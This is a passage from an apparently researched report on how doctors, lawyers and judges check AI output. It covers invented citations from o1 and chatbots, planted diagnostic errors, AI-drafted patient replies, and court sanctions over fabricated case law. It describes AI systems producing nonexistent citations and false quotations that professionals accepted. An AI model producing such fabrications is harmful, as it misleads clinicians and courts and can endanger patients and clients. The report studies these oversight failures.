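The physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight statements, including whether it was reliable, clear and relevant. The median overall score for the AI answers was 4 in both stages, so physicians were no more satisfied with the AI answers they had obtained themselves. In the blinded stage, they rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. These three differences are tentative because testing eight statements separately makes chance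 differences more likely.

A researcher who did not know the source of the answers checked the citations. Of the 1,344 citations in the AI answers, 298 (22%) did not exist. Nearly all of these came from o1, about 65% of whose citations did not exist, and none came from OpenEvidence. In the blinded stage, only 66% of o1's real citations matched the text they accompanied and helped with the patient's problem. If o1's rate of nonexistent citations was the same in both stages, fewer than one in four of its citations in the blinded stage were real and relevant.

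The physicians were no less satisfied with o1. Across all the AI answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation and conclude that hospitals should not rely on physicians as gatekeepers for such tools.

The physicians may not have checked the citations. The human and AI answers in the blinded stage contained 1,502 citations, or about 300 for each physician. Searching for every title would have taken each physician about five hours, at a minute per title. They also had little reason to check, since the hospital's ethics board did not allow anyone to base a patient's care on the answers. In the earlier inequality, *c* was high and *L* was close to zero. The researchers measured satisfaction but not how many sources the physicians opened.

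Satisfaction is also an imprecise measure of whether a reader noticed a fault. None of the eight statements mentioned references, so a physician who found an invented paper could only reflect this by rating the answer lower on reliability or another general quality. Some physicians may have judged the advice against their own knowledge and found it sound, since advice can be sound even if a reference is invented. The researchers did not assess clinical accuracy.

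The study also had only five raters. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that their comparison could detect a difference of about half a point on the five-point scale, so it could have missed a smaller drop in satisfaction. The results show that physicians can be satisfied with an answer whose references are mostly invented, but not that these physicians would have relied on it to treat a patient.

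### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues measured diagnoses rather than satisfaction. In the trial, run in Pakistan in 2025 and later published in NEJM AI, 44 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations for six written cases, either unaltered or with errors planted in three of them. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

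The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult or ignore the recommendations. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with advice containing errors.

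These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the faulty cases would be about 28 points. It was presumably larger among the physicians who read the advice.

Every participant in the trial had received the training, so the result does not show that the training failed. An untrained group might have done worse. The same team has since tested a behavioural nudge in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

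Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a confident colleague might have misled the same physicians just as badly. The trial cannot rule this out because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need a third group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human specialist. If that group did just as badly, the physicians' mistake would be trusting plausible advice, whether it came from a machine or a person.

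A fourth group, working without advice, would show how much harm the errors did. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the flawed advice lowered scores by less than two points, and most of the gap between the groups came from the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85%, nearly all of the gap came from the harm done by the flawed advice.

In *Do as AI say*, an imaging experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, which supports the objection. But the researchers acknowledge that they tested only eight cases and that less experienced physicians were over-represented. The advice was also much shorter than a chatbot's answer, so the experiment does not show whether long, fluent reasoning from a machine is more persuasive than a colleague's note.

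Wrong treatment is just as bad for the patient if the doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague, but that possibility affects the choice of remedy. Warning doctors about AI makes sense if they trust machines too much. If they accept plausible advice from anyone, improving the advice or making it easier to check would be more useful.

### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

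Another possible remedy is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and was asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The AI model was correct about 79% of the time.

Some physicians made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their own answer with the AI's hidden. The researchers also varied whether the AI's diagnosis came with a confidence level alone, a heatmap, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

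Xu and colleagues classed physicians as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who read the prose explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first, the largest increase for any type of explanation. But the order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the physicians' final answers.

The 19-point increase amounts to only three or four physicians, because dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation leaves about 19 in each. Physicians who ignored the AI can also be counted as deferential under this definition. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two images that the AI had misdiagnosed.

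Nature Medicine published a revised version in August 2026. Its abstract, in Stanford's *All Publications*, rightly says only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI's own account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on "thinking for themselves first", which is a stronger claim than the accuracy results support.

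The physicians' poor accuracy without AI also weakens the most reassuring result, that wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. But physicians who seldom knew the answer had little accuracy to lose, however much the AI influenced them, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another leaves the score unchanged.

In a separate experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. On their own they were right about 70% of the time, which left room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. When the AI was right and came with a prose explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points. Their task was too different from the physicians' to compare the results directly.

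The researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, and a larger share of the students were deferential. Expertise probably explains some of the difference. But because students know less, they would also misdiagnose more of the images the AI got wrong, even without deferring to it.

Prose explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than a bare diagnosis did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the prose and by 25.8 points with only the diagnosis and its confidence level. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference is not statistically significant. The prose may have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for those who read it, compared with 0.08 without AI.

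### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

A doctor who does not check an AI system's advice might still notice from patients' progress that it was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from such evidence. They recruited doctors online and asked them to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

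For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

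| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| **Drug that works:** effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated more of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and thought the drug worked better for them. They also believed that the useless drug worked. With that drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 highly sensitive patients and saw about 16 of them recover. This left only about seven untreated patients from whom the physician could learn that recovery was just as common without the drug.

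That cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians had a reasonable basis for comparison among the less sensitive patients. The average physician left 19 of these 30 patients untreated, and about 13 of the 19 recovered. The physicians still rated the drug 47 for this group.

People often come to believe that a useless drug works when most patients recover anyway, so the AI label may not be the cause. Vinas and colleagues had run similar experiments with anonymous internet users, who also followed the false labels even though the classification was not presented as the work of an AI system. This fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the source of wrong information matters less than the information itself. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI also did not predict how they used the drug.

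The physicians may have had good reason to trust the classification at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and doctors normally follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies their early decisions better than it justifies their ratings after 60 patients. The task was also artificial, with one-word labels instead of cited prose. But real outcomes usually arrive later and are harder to interpret, so watching patients' progress is unlikely to reliably replace opening a source.

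### Drafts of messages to patients

AI systems also draft text that doctors would otherwise write, including replies to patients' messages on a hospital's website. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors. One had a mistake in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

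Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four errors. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to measure how carefully doctors review drafts would treat these edited drafts as carefully reviewed, even though the errors remained.

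According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use, although they had missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. As in the Israeli study, their opinion of the tool was a poor indicator of its faults.

Of the four, the outdated vaccine advice is most like a faulty citation, because a doctor can catch it only by knowing the current guidance or looking it up. Catching the two missed emergencies required no outside source, because the warning signs were in the patient's message, next to the draft. Most of the physicians still let the reply through. As with the Nottingham mammograms, having the evidence in view did not prevent the mistake.

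All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have overlooked the same emergencies when writing their own replies. Doctors in real clinics also seem more selective about using drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. Selective use probably keeps some bad drafts from reaching patients, but it also limits the benefit, and the pilots did not consistently save time.

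Human review has worked much better on some clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are often easy to notice because they spoil the sentence around them. A note with a missing symptom still reads well, and the review warns that such omissions may be especially hard to identify. Checking also takes time. The software drafted a note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, but clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

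### Draft radiology reports

Radiologists can check a draft report against the scan it describes. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pilot in which one qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a GPT-4 draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

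The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. The finished reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the drafts, or about eleven errors in 29 reports and eight in 30. Those are too few errors to show whether the drafts changed the readers' accuracy. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which made invented findings stand out but did not help readers notice missing ones. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

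A much larger study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), compared 11,980 X-ray reports that began as AI drafts with the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier without them. A 12-hospital system run by Northwestern Medicine made the drafts available to some of its radiologists between November 2023 and April 2024. Average reporting time fell from 189 seconds to 160 with the drafts, or 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use them showed no such change over the period.

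Faster reporting did not measurably lower quality. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The radiologists who used the drafts also edited them. Their changes typically amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, though some of these changes may have been stylistic.

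This is better evidence about ordinary practice than any of the simulations, but it could miss an increase in rare, serious errors. If 1% of reports normally contain such an error, the 400 reports written without AI would contain about four. If the drafts doubled that rate, the 400 written with them would contain about eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Huang and colleagues also counted corrections to signed reports and found 16 before the drafts and 17 with them, but this count includes only errors that somebody later noticed.

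The same problem affects their test of how well the software flagged unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. It flagged 24 of the 33 that radiologists had reported, but those 33 would not include any that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

AI drafts may help less experienced radiologists most. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, pairs of junior radiologists reported on the same X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with drafts averaged a higher quality score, 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it, so the junior doctors were not the only check on the system's errors.

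Readers' average score can improve even while they accept more of a model's mistakes. The chest-imaging study by Song and colleagues, in which language models explained their diagnoses, measured the two effects separately. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each image and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received only the images and patient details and was right 27% of the time.

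Better reasoning from the model helped readers when its diagnosis was right. AuntMinnie describes a patient with mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, whom three of five readers had misdiagnosed. All five chose the right diagnosis after reading the model's well-argued answer. Across the study, higher-quality reasoning cut the odds of readers rejecting a correct suggestion by 21%, but it raised the odds of their accepting a wrong one by 71%. That increase would raise an acceptance rate of 40% to about 53%. Greater expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

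This is some of the most direct evidence that good writing can mislead professionals as well as lay readers. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad reasoning to cases. For example, a tumour that closely resembles another kind may make a wrong diagnosis both easier to argue for and harder for a radiologist to reject.

### Cited answers in everyday practice

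Doctors already use AI answers with references on a large scale. OpenEvidence, whose ad-supported product is free to doctors, reports about 18 million consultations by American health professionals in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. The New York Times article *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026) gives a company figure of 30 million questions and consultations for May 2026. The company claims that more than 40% of American physicians use the product on an average day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence releases AI-integrated dialer feature to expand its reach with clinicians*. All of these figures come from the company, and they don't measure how often doctors open the sources or change a treatment.

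There is comparatively little research on the product. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies up to January 2026. The product avoided fabricated citations, consistent with the audits of its references, but it sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. It also tended to reinforce doctors' decisions rather than change them. If a doctor is wrong, an answer that agrees with them and cites a real paper gives them little reason to read the paper.

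Sánchez concludes that the evidence on clinical AI justifies monitoring but does not yet establish how often, or how seriously, relying on it harms patients in routine practice. Even a low error rate would affect many answers, however. If OpenEvidence gives 30 million answers a month and misread an important source in one of every 1,000, 30,000 answers a month would be faulty.

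## Lawyers and judges who relied on false authorities

Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, which are cases, statutes or rules. A judge who finds a false authority in a brief can name the lawyer in a published decision and explain what went wrong, whereas a doctor's reliance on a misread paper often leaves no public record. At least four people have a chance to stop a false authority, and published decisions record failures by all of them: the person who drafts the brief, the lawyer who signs it, the opposing lawyer who answers it and the judge who rules on it.

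### A drafter who thought the tool had checked

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He found that the two lawyers responsible had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court.

Castel attached the text of one invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision, with a watermark against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two major American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported the full text and added links to other invented cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image. Lawyers use these databases to check whether a case exists, and for a short time a search for *Varghese* could have brought up its full text.

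Lawyers in 2023 could plausibly say they didn't know that AI invents cases. Brinsa describes a different mistake in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight of their court filings cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI tool said she had believed, wrongly, that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. In the earlier inequality, she would have put *p*, the chance that a citation was wrong, close to zero. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may have little effect on a lawyer who thinks her tool corrects them.

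### A lawyer who edited the draft for six hours

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a lawyer missed errors in briefs he signed. Steven Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug offences. He had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft of the opening brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and followed the same process for the reply brief.

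The briefs contained three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources, although all three sources are real. The main brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The court did overturn such an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but for an unrelated reason. The brief quoted that decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although he had conceded that he had.

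A search for the case names would not have revealed the problem, because both cases exist. Howe needed to open them and check the three quotations, which would have taken half an hour at ten minutes each, as in the earlier example. Two of the quotations appeared again in the reply brief, so he also missed a second chance to check them. Like the physicians who edited faulty replies to patients but left the errors in, Howe put real work into the draft without comparing it with the evidence.

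The judges found the errors themselves. Their first clue was the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They held that Howe could not leave the supervision of AI-written work to his staff, and that citing real cases did not excuse him. He lost his pay for the appeal, and the court removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

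### Opponents who answered without looking

Opposing lawyers also miss false authorities, even though they would seem to have the strongest motive to expose them. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment dispute before the California Court of Appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The defendants' lawyers answered the brief's arguments and won, apparently without noticing the fabrications until the court asked about them.

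The court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000. It refused to make him pay the defendants' legal fees, partly because their lawyers had not alerted it to the problem. They had also failed to document the fees.

The defendants could win without exposing the quotations, because the arguments were weak anyway. Habit may also matter. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have checked an opponent's citations only if they looked odd or supported an unusual point. Lawyers with that habit would not check an invented quotation that supported a routine point in a fluent draft.

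Courts now expect more from lawyers whose opponents cite false authorities. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to nonexistent cases, but did not sanction him. Wilkinson sees a slippery slope in punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, argues that lawyers can no longer assume that an opponent's authority exists or supports the point. Checking the most important cases adds little work, since a lawyer has to read them anyway to answer them. A brief with dozens of minor citations takes more work to check, and the client may have to pay for it.

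The opposing side may be making the same mistake. *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiff and defense attorneys over AI errors* (Currier, 2026) quotes a report on a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified lawyers on both sides for filing briefs with AI-generated errors.

### False cases in a judge's order

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, neither side's lawyer nor the judge noticed that two cited cases were invented. Torres wanted shared custody of a dog, and his former partner's lawyer cited the cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres's lawyer replied to the letter, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases. The trial court adopted the order.

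Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers Who Never Checked* quotes part of the appeal court's account, which links one of the invented cases, *Marriage of Twigg*, to an article on Reddit. A later brief added a decision date and extra references to printed law reports, none of which were in the article. Neither the lawyer who filed that brief nor her client explained where these details came from. The details would have made the citation look more reliable to anyone who didn't search for the case.

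In March 2026, the appeal court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the invented cases, but it still upheld the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order containing the invented cases. The court also sanctioned the lawyer who had first cited them.

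Each later reader had some reason to think the cases were sound. Torres's lawyer saw them in a letter from another lawyer. The judge saw them in an order drafted by the side they worked against, which made them look undisputed. Judges rely on opposing sides to challenge each other, so they can be falsely reassured when neither side has checked the citations.

Other judges have made similar mistakes. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial court's order rested on false cases, and two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders that year. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a database of such decisions, lists an Indian case from January 2026 in which a judge used AI and four of the authorities were fabricated. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), by contrast, a special master appointed by the court to handle part of the case was at first persuaded by a brief's false citations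 but then looked them up.

There is clearer evidence of how often judges use AI than of how often it misleads them. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges. The researchers invited a random sample of 502 from a population of 1,738, and 112 answered.

| Response | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Use an AI tool in judicial work at least weekly | 22.4% |
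| Use one monthly or rarely | 39.2% |
| Have never used any of the listed tools at work | 38.4% |
| Use AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Others in chambers use AI for legal research | 39.8% |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 20.4% |
| Have no official policy on AI | 24.1% |
| Say court administrators have not offered AI training | 45.5% |

Legal research was the judges' most common use of AI, and it is also the use most likely to bring a false authority into an order. The judges used tools built for law more often than general chatbots. That probably reduces the number of invented cases, but Howe's false quotations came from a legal tool, and earlier tests found that such tools still made serious errors.

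More than three-quarters of the invited judges did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually willing to admit using it. Only six appeal judges took part. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 61.6% who use AI at all would be about nine percentage points. The survey covered use, training and policies, so it doesn't measure how often false authorities reach a judge's order.

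### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database is the main public count. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated or otherwise false content. It also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it.

The database held just over 410 cases in September 2025 and 979 in late January 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The running total can only grow, but the quarterly figures have fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

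Some of that fall may disappear as older decisions are found. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November. On 23 November it held fewer than 150 cases from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters. Still, the third quarter would need 86 more cases to match the first.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on 12 October and counted 1,492 from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers.

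Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated authorities were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. Among the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database in late January 2026, 47 involved fabricated material, 16 a misdescribed case or document, and 11 a false quotation. Some entries included more than one type.

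Jeong found nearly the reverse for AI answers that use retrieval, where unsupported citations far outnumbered fabricated ones. This may be partly because many people in the database used chatbots without retrieval. Misdescribed cases are also harder for a judge to catch than invented ones.

Courts seem to be finding more of these harder errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Even after someone finds such an error, a correction may not remove it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned from the other side that a brief contained fabricated quotations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

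### Which lawyers were caught, and why

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Half (50.4%) were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the false material in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%.

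Small practices have fewer people to check a draft, but we can't infer from the figures that their lawyers are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm had the same error rate. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing.

Courts named the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases, and ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those. Vaquill later counted 587 cases involving lawyers, with a tool named in 117. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or one of its models, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These numbers don't show which tools are safer because they don't include how many lawyers used each one without trouble.

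The lawyers' explanations come mainly from court records collected in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. According to Pfefferkorn, the records describe lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues or staff, health problems and caring for relatives. In many of the cases she analysed, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. The lawyer in *Noland* gave the same explanation.

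Lawyers give these reasons to a judge who is deciding how severely to punish them, so they have a motive to claim ignorance rather than admit they didn't care. The explanations still fit the account of checking as a decision, because with a heavy caseload each check takes time from other work, and trust in the tool or a colleague lowers *p*.

Some of these pressures could grow as AI makes drafting faster. In a report from the American public radio station WYSU (2026), a commentator named Patrice predicts that law firms will switch from charging by the hour to charging by the document. A lawyer on a fixed fee could no longer bill the client for time spent checking, and would have more reason to accept the first draft.

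### The missing denominator

Charlotin himself does not think there are many cases, all things considered. To judge whether 2,334 is large, one would need to know how many court filings people wrote with AI, and how many of those contained a false authority. The number of cases in a given period depends on three things:

*n* = *F* × *r* × *q*,

where *n* is the number of cases in the database, *F* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *r* is the share that contain a false authority, and *q* is the chance that a court finds the error and discusses it in a decision that reaches the database. Only *n* is known.

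Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% over the same period, *r* × *q* fell by about 32%. Filings may have become more accurate, or their errors may have become harder to detect. Judges may also have grown tired of writing about the problem. The database doesn't show which of these happened.

The database can also mislead readers about which errors are most common. Suppose 2% of AI-assisted filings cite an invented case and 10% misdescribe a real one. If courts find and discuss half of the invented cases but only one in 20 of the misdescribed ones, the database will gain twice as many invented cases as misdescribed ones, although misdescribed cases are five times as common in filings.

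The count of published decisions varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. Charlotin covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to obtain, so researchers can't use it to compare countries.

Researchers could estimate *r* by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained, much as Xu and colleagues did with computer science papers. For court filings, they would also have to check quotations and descriptions of real cases. A matching sample from before ChatGPT would show how many such errors lawyers made without it.

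### Whether sanctions deter

Most of the penalties are modest. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites a New York judge who put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. At least 313 cases, more than half, had neither. Many of those decisions contain only a warning or an order to explain.

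The largest amount was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Such totals can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Misdescribing real law can also be expensive. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Chicago case in which a motion misrepresented the law 14 times. The court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the lawyer's firm $49,500.

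Some courts also restrict a lawyer's right to practise. Covington's *Treat Generative AI Like a New Hire, Not an Expert* (2026) mentions *Withers v. Aberdeen*, in which a federal judge in Mississippi barred a visiting lawyer from the court for two years.

Judges often punish lawyers for how they respond after an error comes to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit considered a brief whose quotations and assertions the cited cases did not support. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they filed their correction. The prospect of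 a lighter penalty gives lawyers a reason to admit an error quickly, but does less to make them check before filing.

A fine alone may not be enough to make checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check costs the lawyer $25 and catches 90% of wrong citations. If the lawyer thinks 1% of citations are wrong and worries only about a $3,000 fine, checking is worthwhile only if an uncaught error has at least a 93% chance of leading to a fine. If publicity about sanctioned lawyers persuades the lawyer that 3% of citations are wrong, the required chance drops to 31%. Lawyers who are caught also risk embarrassment, lost clients and professional discipline, so the true thresholds are lower.

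The early record does not suggest that sanctions strongly deter lawyers from citing false authorities. After the widely reported sanction in *Mata*, the number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 by mid-October 2026. AI use was also growing, which could hide a deterrent effect. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and researchers were also looking harder for errors, and Charlotin began the database only in 2025.

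A repeat offender's second case shows that a sanction failed only if the lawyer filed the second brief after receiving the first sanction. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including a family-court lawyer who appeared in four within 30 days. Because those four cases came so close together, the lawyer had probably filed some of the briefs before any court objected.

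People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group, because they have no professional licence to lose. If professional sanctions were deterring lawyers, the lawyers' share of the database should have fallen as sanctions became more common and more severe. Among American cases involving lawyers or self-represented people, lawyers accounted for 42% of the total in October 2025 and 39% of the cases added over the next year. A drop that small could easily come from differences in how fast the two groups took up AI or how closely courts examined their filings.

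Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the falling quarterly numbers. These should help both groups, which fits the nearly constant split between them. A quarterly breakdown of the 2026 decline would test this explanation more directly. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster than the others, sanctions or training would be a more likely cause.

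## Controlled studies of legal work with AI

Controlled experiments could measure how often a careful lawyer catches a false authority before filing, which court decisions can't show. But most experiments on legal work have measured speed and the quality of the finished product instead, and most have recruited law students.

### Checking recommendations against a court file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, is the closest existing test of whether legally trained readers notice an AI system's mistakes. It tested software for reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each debt-collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In a sample of 92 requests reviewed without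 AI, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have barred judgment, such as missing proof of who owned the debt.

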